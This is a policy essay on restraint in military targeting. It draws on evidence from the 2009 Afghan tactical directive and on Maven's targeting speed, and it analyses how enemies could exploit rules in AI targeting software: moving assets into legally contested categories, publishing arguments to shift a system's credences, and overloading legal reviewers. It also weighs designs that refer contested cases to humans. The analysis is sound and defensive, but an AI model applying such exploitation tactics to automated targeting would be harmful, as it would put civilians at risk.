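On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), issued a tactical directive restricting air strikes and artillery. He told leaders at every level to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be, and admitted that this restraint would put troops at risk.

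Civilian deaths caused by the coalition fell quickly. NATO counted 19 in roughly the first eight weeks, compared with 151 in the same period a year earlier (Los Angeles Times, 2009). *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reports that civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 percent over the first year. ISAF also killed or wounded half as many civilians per combat incident, down from about 0.04 to 0.02, so less fighting doesn't explain the change.

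The directive explains only part of the drop, which Felter and Shapiro date from late May, weeks before it was issued. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study for the US Joint Staff, reports that an incident at Bala Balouk that month had already prompted major efforts to reduce civilian casualties. It also finds that ISAF's earlier directive of 2007 had failed to reduce the worst incidents. Human forces respond to their commanders' emphasis as well as to written rules, whereas software would apply a rule from the first day whether or not commanders emphasised it.

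Total civilian deaths still rose. The United Nations counted more than 2,400 in 2009, the most in any year since the 2001 invasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths in 2009 were most since invasion, U.N. says*. Insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to the increase. Counting only the deaths ISAF caused therefore makes the policy look better than it was.

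### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

American deaths rose sharply after the directive. The Washington Times' *Increase in battlefield deaths linked to new rules of engagement in Afghanistan* (2013) reports 499 in 2010, about three times the 2008 figure, while troop numbers roughly doubled from 40,000 to 85,000. The death rate therefore rose from about 4 per 1,000 troops to about 6. It fell back to about 4 in 2011, when there were 419 deaths among roughly 100,000 troops.

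The restrictions could plausibly have led to deaths. Felter and Shapiro describe a team of US Army Rangers who came under fire from a thick-walled compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the team's own weapons couldn't stop the shooting. They asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The Pulitzer Center reported another incident in which soldiers under fire thought they had to identify the gunman before shooting back, and the attackers escaped while the soldiers waited.

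The best-known example, the battle at Ganjgal in September 2009, is weaker evidence. Headquarters refused an American captain's requests for air strikes for hours, and five Americans died. Critics blamed the new directive, but the military inquiry found that it was not the reason for the lack of artillery support, according to Truthout. An officer who had turned down requests cited garbled radio calls, uncertainty about where friendly troops were, and how close the village was. The concern about the village does sound like the directive, so the soldiers' suspicion was understandable.

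Defenders of the policy attribute the deaths instead to the new troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, tests the critics' claim using only deaths in ground engagements, where troops are most likely to call for air support. The rate of these deaths was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. It also fell by 26 percent between 2010 and 2011.

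Neither comparison settles the matter. Comparing 2006 with 2012 leaves out the years in dispute. The decline after 2010 followed a revised directive from McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, who lifted restrictions that subordinate commanders had added. He also required troops to establish that no civilians were present before an air or artillery strike, except in self-defence. The decline is therefore consistent with both a critic's claim that loosening the rules helped and Kolenda's claim that tightening them did.

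Deaths in firefights are also the wrong measure in the bomb-maker's case, because his victims would be counted among deaths from homemade bombs. Those bombs killed more NATO troops in Afghanistan than anything else did.

The Joint Staff study calls the effort to reduce civilian casualties a "win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties. That may be right, but several of the people who reached such conclusions had helped run the policy. Kolenda advised McChrystal, and Felter led the ISAF team that promoted restraint to the troops.

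### Did restraint reduce later attacks?

The case that restraint saves soldiers rests largely on research by Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro. They used military records from 15 months of the Afghan war to compare districts where ISAF had harmed civilians with similar districts where it hadn't, and counted attacks over the following six weeks. The comparison can show that civilian harm affects later attacks only if that harm is partly a matter of luck among districts with similar amounts of fighting. Otherwise, a district might have more civilian casualties and more attacks because the war was getting worse there.

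Press reports differ widely on the size of the effect. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* reported six extra clashes after an average incident, which killed or wounded two Afghans. In a talk reported by RFE/RL, Shapiro gave a much lower figure, saying that avoiding two such incidents would prevent one attack in an average-sized district. In Helmand, avoiding ten would prevent six attacks and one American casualty.

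Felter and Shapiro report similar patterns elsewhere. In Iraq, the median incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about two more attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. At province level, it also led to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the following week. A separate study by ISAF advisers found that attacks in Afghanistan stayed higher for 14 weeks after such incidents. Insurgents also suffered a backlash when they harmed civilians, but a smaller one.

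These studies measure the effect of harming civilians, not the effect of the directive, but a rough calculation connects the two. ISAF-caused casualties fell by 0.02 per combat incident, and the average harmful incident had two victims, so there was about one fewer harmful incident per 100 combat incidents. That prevented half an attack on Shapiro's figure, and only six attacks even on Time's.

By the same arithmetic, it would take about 1,000 combat incidents in Helmand to prevent one American casualty. If refusing air support caused even one extra casualty in those 1,000 incidents, the gain would disappear. The calculation leaves out any effect that lasted longer than six weeks, such as better relations with villagers, so it probably understates the benefit. But it suggests that the effect on attacks was too small to show up in national casualty figures.

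Air strikes that kill insurgents can also prevent attacks. *Changing the Course of War through Targeted Aerial Strikes*, a study of Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009, finds that strikes limited the insurgents' simpler counterattacks. A full account of the effects of legal restraint would have to count the attacks that forgone strikes might have prevented.

Introducing the directive in some districts months before others, in random order, would have been the cleanest way to test whether it caused the changes that followed. Researchers could still learn something by using records of refused requests to compare firefights in which headquarters approved an air strike with similar ones in which it refused because of the risk to civilians. They could track casualties on the day and attacks over the next few months. They would have to match the firefights on enemy strength and distance from houses, since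 refusals would be more common in villages. Counting bomb deaths separately would show whether insurgents who escaped killed people later.

### How much carries over to the bomb-maker

The directive mostly limited fire that endangered bystanders, often while troops were under attack. Those situations seldom involve the legal disagreements that the three rules address. Every reading allows soldiers to shoot back at a gunman in a compound, subject to the limit on excessive civilian harm. A dispute over direct participation would probably not have led a system that follows the strictest reading to refuse the Rangers their missile.

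Because the bomb-maker is alone and nobody is under fire, sparing him puts troops in less immediate danger than the directive sometimes did, but it may earn less goodwill. His neighbours might see him as one of their own, or they might be glad to be rid of a man whose bombs can kill them too.

Local opinion can affect how many bombs troops find. In January 2010, US Marines in Garmsir district held their fire while an angry crowd threw bricks and injured several of them. Over the next few months, the unit was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding bombs, largely because residents told the Marines where the bombs were. Felter and Shapiro attribute this to the unit's restraint. One battalion's experience doesn't prove that, but a military deciding whether to kill a bomb-maker should at least consider how many tips it might lose.

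Kolenda describes the opposite case. American forces hunted a respected elder because a rival had fed them false information, and the elder began an insurrection. Officers later worked with other elders, and he stopped fighting about six months afterwards. The original error was factual, so a rule about conflicting legal readings would not have prevented it. The case still suggests that attacking a man whom a community regards as a civilian can create more fighters than it removes.

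### Friction with allies

National caveats, the limits that states put on their own forces, made the work in Afghanistan less evenly shared and harder to coordinate. At NATO's Riga summit in November 2006, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to send troops to help in the south only in an emergency, which left American, British, Canadian and Dutch forces with most of the fighting there.

Caveats can also endanger the civilians they are meant to protect. *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest*, a Defense One article on research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, warns that misunderstandings about who may do what can make civilian harm more likely. Troops with heavy caveats may not expect combat and may be less prepared for it. The article gives no figures and also credits caveats with preventing harm, so it doesn't show how much net harm they caused.

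Some Afghan units relied on American firepower and disliked ISAF's decisions to withhold it. A system that followed the strictest reading would create the same kind of friction with an ally that depended on it for support. When one force holds back, a less precise one may fire instead. According to Kolenda, Afghan forces caused increasing civilian harm with artillery and mortars in populated areas after they took the lead in 2013.

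But attacking can also cause friction. President Hamid Karzai publicly asked ISAF to reduce civilian casualties as early as 2005, and the issue damaged relations for years. A government that chose the American reading to please one ally might anger the ally in whose country the bomb-maker lives.

### Speed and the Maven Smart System

Delay matters more when the rest of the targeting process is fast. The US military's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built mainly by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets and suggests which forces could attack them.

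The strongest evidence on staffing comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues cite this work for the claim that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but they seem to have misread it, since the hundredfold reduction was in staff.

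Evidence on time is thinner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an anonymous official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war against Iran, wrote that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. Both sources are close to the programme, and no public test compares similar targets with and without the system.

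Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that more targets were hit per day in the first days than in any other American or Israeli campaign in recent decades. It is unknown how much of that pace came from Maven and how much from the number of aircraft and missiles available.

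The table shows what a legal pause would do at this tempo. It assumes the same share of contested cases, detection errors and 15-minute reviews as the earlier example. The last row uses the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Probasco describes as a hope for the future.

| Tempo | Referrals | Lawyer time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 342 targets a day (average in Iran) | 48 a day | 12 hours a day |
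| 1,000 targets a day (first day in Iran) | 140 a day | 35 hours a day |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (Army goal) | 140 an hour | 35 lawyers working at once |

At the average pace in Iran, two lawyers could handle the referrals. Referral would delay each of those strikes by at least 15 minutes, but it wouldn't reduce the number of strikes per day, because strikes on other targets could go ahead. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the referrals would require more lawyers than the 20 people in the targeting cell. A military that wanted that speed would have to settle most legal disputes beforehand or let the system hold fire when they arise.

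Many planned air strikes have time for a 15-minute pause. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US process for planning daily air missions takes 72 hours, so the pause would add about 0.3 percent. They want AI to shorten that process, which would make the pause a larger share of it. For a missile launcher about to drive away, 15 minutes could be too long, but the authorities agree that a launcher is a lawful target.

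Moving quickly can also do harm. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base killed at least 175 people, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. A system that detects legal disagreements would not have flagged the school, since every authority forbids attacking a functioning school. A reviewer with time to check the age of the intelligence might have noticed the problem. A pause could therefore help partly because the reviewer happens to catch factual errors.

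### Restraint that a commander can lift

The Afghan limits were policy, and commanders changed them repeatedly. Petraeus revised McChrystal's directive after 13 months and barred subordinates from adding their own restrictions. In October 2017, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis dropped a rule that US forces had to be in contact with the enemy before calling in an air strike. Strikes and civilian casualties both increased over the following years, according to The Diplomat (2020).

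This flexibility limits the damage a bad rule can do, but it also makes the protection unreliable. *From Principle to Practice*, a study of US strategy in Afghanistan, concludes that the military made serious efforts to reduce the risk from air strikes only when its doctrine stressed winning over the population. Outside pressure for accountability had little immediate effect.

A restriction built into software could be more dependable, but a mistake in it could do more harm. How hard the restriction is to change depends on where it is built in. An officer might change a setting in minutes, while a rule in the program's code needs engineers and testing. A tendency that a model learned in training may be even harder to remove. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in 90-day cycles. The air war against Iran lasted 38 days, so a mistaken restriction that had to wait for the next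 version could have stayed in place for the whole campaign.

Software also lacks the judgment that McChrystal asked of his troops. He wrote that he couldn't prescribe the right use of force for every situation and expected leaders to follow his intent. Some responded by adding restrictions he hadn't ordered. Software wouldn't add any, but it would keep applying the original rule in situations its designers hadn't foreseen.

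A supplier's restrictions can hinder the military in a different way. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude provided Maven's language features, barred Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026 it refused to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS. Field commanders could not lift the limits, even though they were in a contract rather than in code. The government responded by changing suppliers, which a senior Pentagon official said took a lot of work on classified networks.

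### A war between major powers

The main military benefit of restraint in Afghanistan would probably shrink in a war between major powers. Felter and Shapiro argue that civilian casualties do little to stop an army from massing firepower and taking ground in a conventional war, where it depends less on tips and cooperation from the population. Forgoing a target could also matter more if the enemy could destroy ships or air bases in return.

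Restraint could still have military value. The Joint Staff study says its lessons also apply to major combat, and cites the political impact of civilian casualties in the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) argues that reducing civilian harm helps make force precise and effective and gives an adversary less material for propaganda. Allies may also be more valuable in such a war, and an allied government that loses public support over civilian deaths might close its bases to American aircraft. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on much less data than the Afghan research.

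The number of contested cases would also change. In 2003, Iraqi uniforms and military equipment made it easier to tell soldiers from civilians, although some Iraqi forces fought without uniforms. A war between regular armies should produce fewer disputes over people like the bomb-maker and more over objects that fund the war. For a major oil exporter, those could include its main ports and refineries. Refusing to attack them on the strictest reading could give up far more military advantage than sparing one bomb-maker, but few of these targets can move, so there would usually be time to get a lawyer's answer.

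## How an enemy could exploit each rule

The disadvantages of restraint depend partly on how the enemy responds. If an armed group learns that a targeting system won't attack people in a legally contested category, it has a reason to put more of its people and equipment into that category.

Let V be the value of an asset to the enemy, c the cost of moving it into the contested category, and Δp the resulting rise in the chance that the other side refuses to attack it. The move pays when

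Δp × V > c

If the enemy values the asset at 10 and the burden of the move at 3, the move is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of refusal by more than 0.3.

Every reading permits an attack on the bomb-maker while he is building for a planned ambush, so he could build bombs to stockpile instead. His group would lose whatever it gains from making bombs and planning attacks together. Many groups may already separate the two for ordinary reasons, so a stockpile isn't evidence that a group has studied the ICRC's guidance.

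The table shows the calculation for each rule, assuming that the army would otherwise be certain to attack the asset and that the system detects every contested case.

| Rule | Rise in the chance of refusal | Enemy's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest reading | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Credence-weighted, with 0.4 in the narrow reading | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Credence-weighted, with 0.3 in the narrow reading | 0 | −3.0 |
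| Escalation to the even-handed reviewer | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Escalation to a reviewer who approves 95 percent of cases | 0.05 | −2.5 |

The even-handed reviewer approves 80 percent of lawful strikes and 20 percent of unlawful ones, or 56 percent of all strikes when the credence that a strike is unlawful is 0.4. A reviewer who approves nearly everything is much harder to exploit, but would be a bad choice for the job because they would also approve nearly all unlawful strikes. Resistance to exploitation alone is therefore a poor test of a rule.

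### Certain refusal under the strictest reading

When refusal is certain, an enemy benefits from the move as long as its drawbacks total less than 10. The strictest-reading rule also does not account for a target's importance, so an enemy gains most by moving its most valuable assets.

The enemy gains less when the army has options that every reading permits. Suppose the bombs and tools account for 6 of the 10, and the man for 4. If the army destroys the workshop while it is empty, the legal dispute saves the enemy only the 4, a net gain of 1 after subtracting 3 for the move. If the army can also capture the man, the dispute saves the enemy nothing, and the move leaves it 3 worse off.

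### Pushing a credence across the line

With the earlier values, the credence-weighted rule protects the bomb-maker only if the credence in the narrow reading is above one third. This threshold rises with the importance of the target. If striking a man were worth 40 instead of 10, the threshold would be 40 / (40 + 20), or two thirds, and the system would attack him at a credence of 0.4. An enemy would therefore find it harder to protect its most valuable people this way than under the strictest reading.

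An enemy, or a government that supports it, could publish legal arguments for the protective reading in the hope of raising its credence from 0.30 to 0.34. That increase would cross the threshold and protect everyone in the category at once. If protecting each of 100 bomb-makers is worth 10 to the enemy, a campaign that costs 30 is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of crossing the threshold by more than 3 percentage points. The same campaign would achieve nothing if the credence started at 0.1, because the credence would stay below the threshold.

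There seems to be no public case of anyone trying this on targeting software. Military lawyers call the use of law as a weapon of war "lawfare", but governments also apply the word to honest critics. Excluding suspect authors would be hard to do fairly, because some are honest and even a self-interested argument can be correct. Software that automatically updated its credences from newly published articles would be easy to mislead, so it would be safer to have lawyers judge the reasoning and ignore how often it appears in print.

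### Filling the reviewers' queue

Escalation gives an enemy a reason to produce many doubtful cases. In the earlier example, four lawyers could answer 160 cases a day, enough for the 140 that the system referred. If extra doubtful cases raised the total to 240, a third would get no answer. With holding fire as the default, the chance of refusal under the reviewer who approves 95 percent of cases would rise from 0.05 to

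1 − (0.95 × 160/240) ≈ 0.37

Moving an asset into the contested category benefits the enemy only once referrals exceed 218 a day, which is 78 more than usual. The enemy would also have to create the extra cases, so the tactic makes sense only if they take few resources or protect many assets.

Reviewing the waiting cases in order of military importance would make this tactic less effective, because the delay would then protect only the least valuable targets. If the system instead struck by default while cases waited, the enemy would gain nothing from the delay, but the system would attack people whose cases no lawyer had read.

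There appears to be no documented example of an enemy deliberately overloading legal reviewers. However, an enemy might not need to add much to their workload. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council of six places affected by conflict, finds that AI already generates targets faster than people can validate them.

### Human shields and protected sites

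Armed forces have long tried to benefit from their opponents' legal restraint. The best-known method is using civilians as human shields to protect forces or military objectives from attack. The practice violates IHL and is a war crime. According to *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* (2019), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, armed forces facing human shields must choose between causing civilian casualties that may undermine their legitimacy and accepting a military disadvantage.

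The Islamic State used human shields during the 2016 campaign to retake Mosul. The political scientists Gordon and Perugini note that Pope Francis expressed concern that October over the use of more than 200 men and boys as shields in the city. Iraqi forces recaptured Mosul the following July, but the shields may have prevented individual strikes.

States have used similar methods. Syrian government forces set up operations centres in hospitals and built gun positions on school roofs while pupils studied below, according to *A Chink in the Armor*, a law journal article that draws on a 2012 United Nations report. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli soldiers across different units had used Palestinian civilians as shields in Gaza, with encouragement from commanders. Troops short of drones and dogs sent Palestinians to clear tunnels and buildings, according to Anadolu's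 *Israel's use of Palestinians as human shields in Gaza widespread*. Israeli authorities are investigating 16 suspected cases.

Most of these abuses exploit law on which the authorities agree. They all accept, for example, that a gun on a school roof is a military objective and that an attacker must not cause excessive harm to the pupils. A system would therefore face the same problem under all three rules, because none of them covers how to weigh civilian harm when the readings agree.

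Lawyers disagree about the status of voluntary human shields. Bouchié de Belle, in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, holds that they remain civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* treats people who volunteer to shield a military objective as direct participants who lose their immunity from attack, while those who are forced to do so keep it. A strictest-reading system would protect both groups, so an enemy could gain by persuading supporters to stand beside its equipment.

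The broader reading is hard to apply because a camera can't show whether someone on a roof volunteered. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that soldiers can't reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. An attacker who assumes that shields are volunteers may kill people whom the enemy forced onto the roof.

### Does restraint encourage shielding?

The incentive is plausible, and Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, has worked it out in a formal model. Rebels choose r, the share of their fighters who hide among civilians, and a government chooses how much force to use in populated areas. The number k measures how effectively that force kills the hidden fighters, and θ how strongly the government objects to killing civilians. An extra unit of force gains the government r × k and costs it θ, so the government attacks only if r is greater than θ/k. If the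 rebels know all this, they hide as many fighters as they can without provoking an attack:

r = θ/k, up to a maximum of 1

When k is 0.5, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the hidden share from 20 to 60 percent. Greater restraint encourages hiding in this version of the model, but no civilians die because the rebels stop just short of the point where the government would attack.

Civilians die when rebels are unsure how restrained the government is. More abusive governments attack and reveal what they are like, while more moderate ones hold back. A government that cares about its reputation is less likely to attack, but this gives rebels more reason to hide among civilians. In another version, rebels may even want to draw fire. They must care more about their reputation than the government does about its own, and already be fairly popular. People must also be able to think well of both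 sides, so that a humane government doesn't make the rebels look worse.

Humphreys also considers what may happen if the world punishes governments less for civilian deaths. Rebels who know the government's intentions would hide less, but Humphreys conjectures that violence would increase where those intentions are uncertain. Loosening the rules could therefore reduce shielding and still leave civilians worse off.

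No one has tested the model against data. A test would be difficult because hiding and violence affect each other, so a district with many hidden fighters and few air strikes could fit several explanations. The studies of the 2009 Afghan directive don't settle the question either, because they measured attacks and casualties rather than where fighters chose to live. The Gaza reports suggest that the enemy's restraint is not the only cause, because soldiers who use a civilian to look for explosives aren't relying on that restraint.

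Shielding also has limits. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War*, in Ethics & International Affairs, gives the example of an arms depot. An attacker can usually find a similar one elsewhere, so even a modest number of civilians may make the attack disproportionate. A decisive target would justify more harm, so the enemy would need more shields to protect it. The strictest-reading rule has no such limit when it bars an attack on a protected person.

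### The "revolving door"

The American objection to narrow readings of direct participation is largely about incentives. The Department of Defense holds that civilians who regained protection after every hostile act would be better off than lawful combatants, whom an enemy may attack while they sleep or queue for a meal. It argues that protecting the "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would put the civilian population at greater risk, presumably because soldiers would become more suspicious of every farmer. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of Canada's military legal service whom the department cites, compares this to a carnival shooting gallery where soldiers wait for an opponent to pop out from behind a door. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* records that the July 2023 revision left this objection unchanged and made its two main changes elsewhere.

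Civilians who fight are better off than lawful combatants only in being less exposed to attack. A state that captures them can prosecute them for fighting, whereas lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war.

In the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Melzer concedes much of the American argument. He limits the revolving door to civilians who take part spontaneously, sporadically or without organisation, and denies it to people with a continuous combat function in an armed group. He writes that the group would otherwise have an advantage over a state's soldiers and a reason to operate as "farmers by day and fighters by night". He also fears that the disadvantaged side would lose confidence in IHL and stretch or ignore it.

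Melzer accepts that giving the remaining civilians back their protection from attack between hostile acts makes an army's job harder, but thinks this is necessary to prevent mistaken and arbitrary attacks. During those intervals, the army can still use force in self-defence or under the rules that govern policing.

This reply works well for the people who plant bombs for a group. It works less well for the man who makes the bombs, because he has no continuous combat function and never loses his protection from attack. Soldiers in support roles get no such protection, as Maddocks points out, which looks like the imbalance that worries Melzer. But a civilian in a state's munitions factory far from the fighting keeps his protection even under the American Manual. Whether the bomb-maker has an unfair advantage depends on whether he is more like the soldier or the factory worker, which is what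 the authorities disagreed about in the first place.

An enemy could also exploit the rules on leaving an armed group. The Department of Defense puts the burden on former members to show opposing forces clearly that they have left for good. Melzer would accept conduct such as a lasting return to civilian life as evidence of leaving, and in cases of doubt would presume that the person is protected from attack. A fighter could more easily fake a departure under Melzer's approach, but the American approach is more dangerous for someone who has really left and is too afraid of his former comrades to announce it.

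### Fighting without a uniform

The United States makes a similar objection to Additional Protocol I's rules on uniforms. Under the Third Geneva Convention, members of militias and resistance movements qualify as prisoners of war if their unit has a commander, follows the law of war, carries its weapons openly and wears a recognisable sign. Article 44(3) of the Protocol waives the sign requirement where the nature of the fighting prevents fighters from distinguishing themselves, but they must still carry their weapons openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. According to Articles of War, the United States believes waiving the sign endangers civilians and makes enemy fighters harder to identify.

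The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol presents the article as a compromise, meant to encourage guerrillas to follow the law of war by giving them more legal protection. A fighter who could never qualify as a prisoner of war would have less reason to obey the other rules. The article keeps the general duty of fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, and those who fail even the relaxed test lose prisoner-of-war status.

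Each side describes a real incentive, and nobody seems to have measured which is stronger. Some allies share part of the American concern. Britain, for example, joined the Protocol but declared that the exception can apply only in occupied territory and in wars of national liberation.

This dispute matters less for a targeting system than the one over the revolving door, because it mainly concerns how a state must treat fighters after capturing them. An armed fighter on the way to an attack is a lawful target on every reading, with or without a uniform. The relaxed rule could create more doubt about who is a fighter, but that is a question of fact rather than law. The United States holds that customary law lets its own troops pose as civilians to capture enemy soldiers, though it generally discourages this because it blurs the distinction between fighters and civilians.

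### Duties that survive an enemy's violation

One answer to the exploitation argument is that an enemy's violation doesn't release the other side from its duties. Bouchié de Belle takes this view of human shields, and American policy has moved towards it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, a 2016 revision of the Manual requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields, including when commanders judge whether an attack would be excessive.

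The moral case for this is strong, because the person on the roof usually isn't the one who broke the law. But the incentive remains, and a commander who accepts the duty may still lose the target. It also has little bearing on the bomb-maker, because his group doesn't violate IHL by having a civilian build bombs for storage. The question in his case is what duties the attacker had in the first place.

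### Abuse by one's own side

Permissive readings also give commanders an incentive to search for legal arguments that would allow a strike. If a strike is worth 10 to a commander and the effort of finding an argument is equivalent to losing 3, the search is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of approval by more than 0.3. If a language model reduces that effort to almost nothing, almost any increase in the chance of approval makes the search worthwhile.

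McAvoy and colleagues report that some parties to recent conflicts have classified civilian objects as military objectives too broadly, in some cases on the ground that the objects sustain the war. An attacker can exploit legal disagreement in this way by choosing a reading that makes the target lawful, much as an enemy can exploit it by moving assets into a contested category so that a protective reading covers them.

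An enemy can also adopt a permissive reading. The American Manual cites a 1989 army memorandum which concluded that the more than 900 civilians on the Manhattan Project were liable to attack because of their importance. By the same reasoning, an enemy could claim the right to kill American weapons scientists today. The United States accepts some consequences of this kind, and the Manual acknowledges that the president, as commander-in-chief, would be a legitimate target in wartime. A government choosing a reading should consider which of its own civilians that reading would expose to attack.

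The exploitation argument still has force, but these points mean that a government can't avoid abuse by choosing the most permissive reading. The government could abuse that reading itself, and its victims would include people who had done nothing to exploit the rules.

### Keeping the rule secret

A military might keep its rule secret so that an enemy can't exploit it. If the enemy thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that a contested category will protect an asset worth 10, its expected gain is 2, so giving up 3 to get that protection isn't worthwhile.

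But legislators, courts and allies can't hold a government to a rule they have never seen. Civilians also need some idea of what conduct exposes them to attack. Secrecy may not last anyway, since an enemy can work out the rule by watching which of its people the army attacks and which it leaves alone.

Partial secrecy is easier to defend. Governments already publish military manuals while keeping many rules of engagement classified. A state could publish its readings of the law and how it handles disagreements, but show the exact thresholds only to courts and legislators with security clearance. This would protect the credence-weighted rule better than the strictest-reading rule, which has no threshold to hide.

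Refusing strikes at random would deter exploitation without secrecy. A system that refused a quarter of contested strikes by lottery would keep the chance of refusal below 0.3, and the government could publish the odds. But this would be intolerable, because one man could be killed and another spared at random when both had done the same thing.

### Responding to a pattern

A person can notice when an enemy is adapting to a rule. Suppose a government publishes its rule, and soon afterwards nominations of people who build bombs to stockpile rise from 10 a day to 30. An officer could ask why the number had tripled, whereas a system applying a fixed rule would treat the thirtieth case exactly like the first.

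That officer would need to see the totals, because a lawyer who reads one file at a time will miss the pattern, just as the software does. Counting is easy to automate, but someone still has to interpret the result, because better surveillance or a larger supply of explosives could produce the same increase.

The pattern is evidence about the group's behaviour but reveals little about any one man. If the army would have spared a bomb-maker last month, his group's decision to employ more people like him isn't a good reason to kill him now. The army could instead put more effort into capturing bomb-makers and destroying empty workshops. If that failed, senior officials could change the government's reading of the law for every case and give reasons that lawyers could examine.

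## Combining the rules and deciding who sets them

A government doesn't have to use one rule for every case. Its system could proceed where every reading permits an act, refuse where every reading forbids it, and treat only the cases where readings disagree as difficult. For a decision-support system, "proceed" would still mean sending the nomination to a human for the usual approval.

### A layered design

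The contested cases need an order of steps, such as this one:

1. If the state's own reading forbids the act, refuse.
2. If every reading permits another option that achieves most of the same gain, propose that option.
3. If there is time, and the stakes justify the cost of asking, refer the case to someone entitled to commit the state to a reading.
4. Otherwise, hold fire.

Credences matter less here than under the credence-weighted rule. They help determine which cases a human should review, but no credence is high enough to authorise a contested strike. A badly chosen credence may waste a lawyer's time or let a target escape, but it can't lead to anyone's death unless a human approves the strike.

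The table shows how the design would treat four cases.

| Case | Readings | Time available | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb-maker at his bench | US permits, ICRC forbids | Weeks | Proposes capturing him or destroying the empty workshop |
| An oil depot that only raises money for an armed group | US permits, mainstream reading forbids | Months | Refers the question to a minister |
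| The bomb-maker driving away, with no bombs in the car | US permits, ICRC forbids | Five minutes | Holds fire and keeps watching |
| Tear gas at a German guard post | US permits, Germany forbids | Seconds | Refuses to use the gas |

The bomb-maker at his bench is the easiest of these cases. Under the values given earlier, destroying the empty workshop is better than striking him, so the system would need a lawyer only if that option disappeared, for instance because he began moving his tools from house to house and nobody could arrest him.

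For the oil depot, suppose the credence in the narrow reading is 0.7, destroying the depot is worth 60 if lawful, and an unlawful strike is worth −20 as before. The credence-weighted rule gives

(0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × −20) = 4

so it would attack a depot that it considers more likely than not to be protected. Under the layered design, the depot's high value is a reason to ask a minister. If the minister is right 80 percent of the time and asking costs 2, referral is worth 9.6. The depot can't move, so the minister can take a month over the answer, which will also cover every similar depot.

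In five minutes, the man in the car will reach a crowded market, where the drone will lose him. At a credence of 0.3 in the narrow reading, holding fire gives up a strike worth only 1, but at 0.1 it gives up a strike worth 7, which is a real loss. A government that is 90 percent sure of the broad reading should give its system that credence before the mission.

The guard post example shows why the state's own prohibition has to come first. A credence-weighted system that favoured the American reading could use the gas and so overrule the government that owns the system. A German soldier who disagreed with the German manual would have no right to do that either. But this veto still leaves the guards with a machine gun, so the layered design can lead to a worse outcome than the one it prevents. The ministry could foresee this problem when it equips the post, but software can't fix it during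 an incident at the gate.

### What the layers leave unsolved

Several weaknesses of the single rules remain when they are combined. In the earlier example, the detector misses 5 of the 50 contested cases a day, and the system would handle those as if the law were clear. A reviewer who approves nearly everything is still dangerous, though fewer cases reach them. An enemy can still gain time by moving assets into a contested category, unless the army has an alternative that every reading permits.

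The layered design also has a weakness of its own. Under the strictest-reading rule, every new authority can only forbid more. Here a new authority can shrink both of the clear layers:

proceed = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

refuse = everything outside P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Adding a cautious authority moves acts from "proceed" to "contested", which mostly creates work. Adding a permissive one is more worrying, because it moves acts from "refuse" to "contested". If a government publishes a manual that lets its forces attack any hospital treating enemy fighters, not every reading forbids the attack any longer, so an officer could approve it. The veto held by the state that owns the system prevents this, unless that state wrote the manual.

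### Settling disputes before the mission

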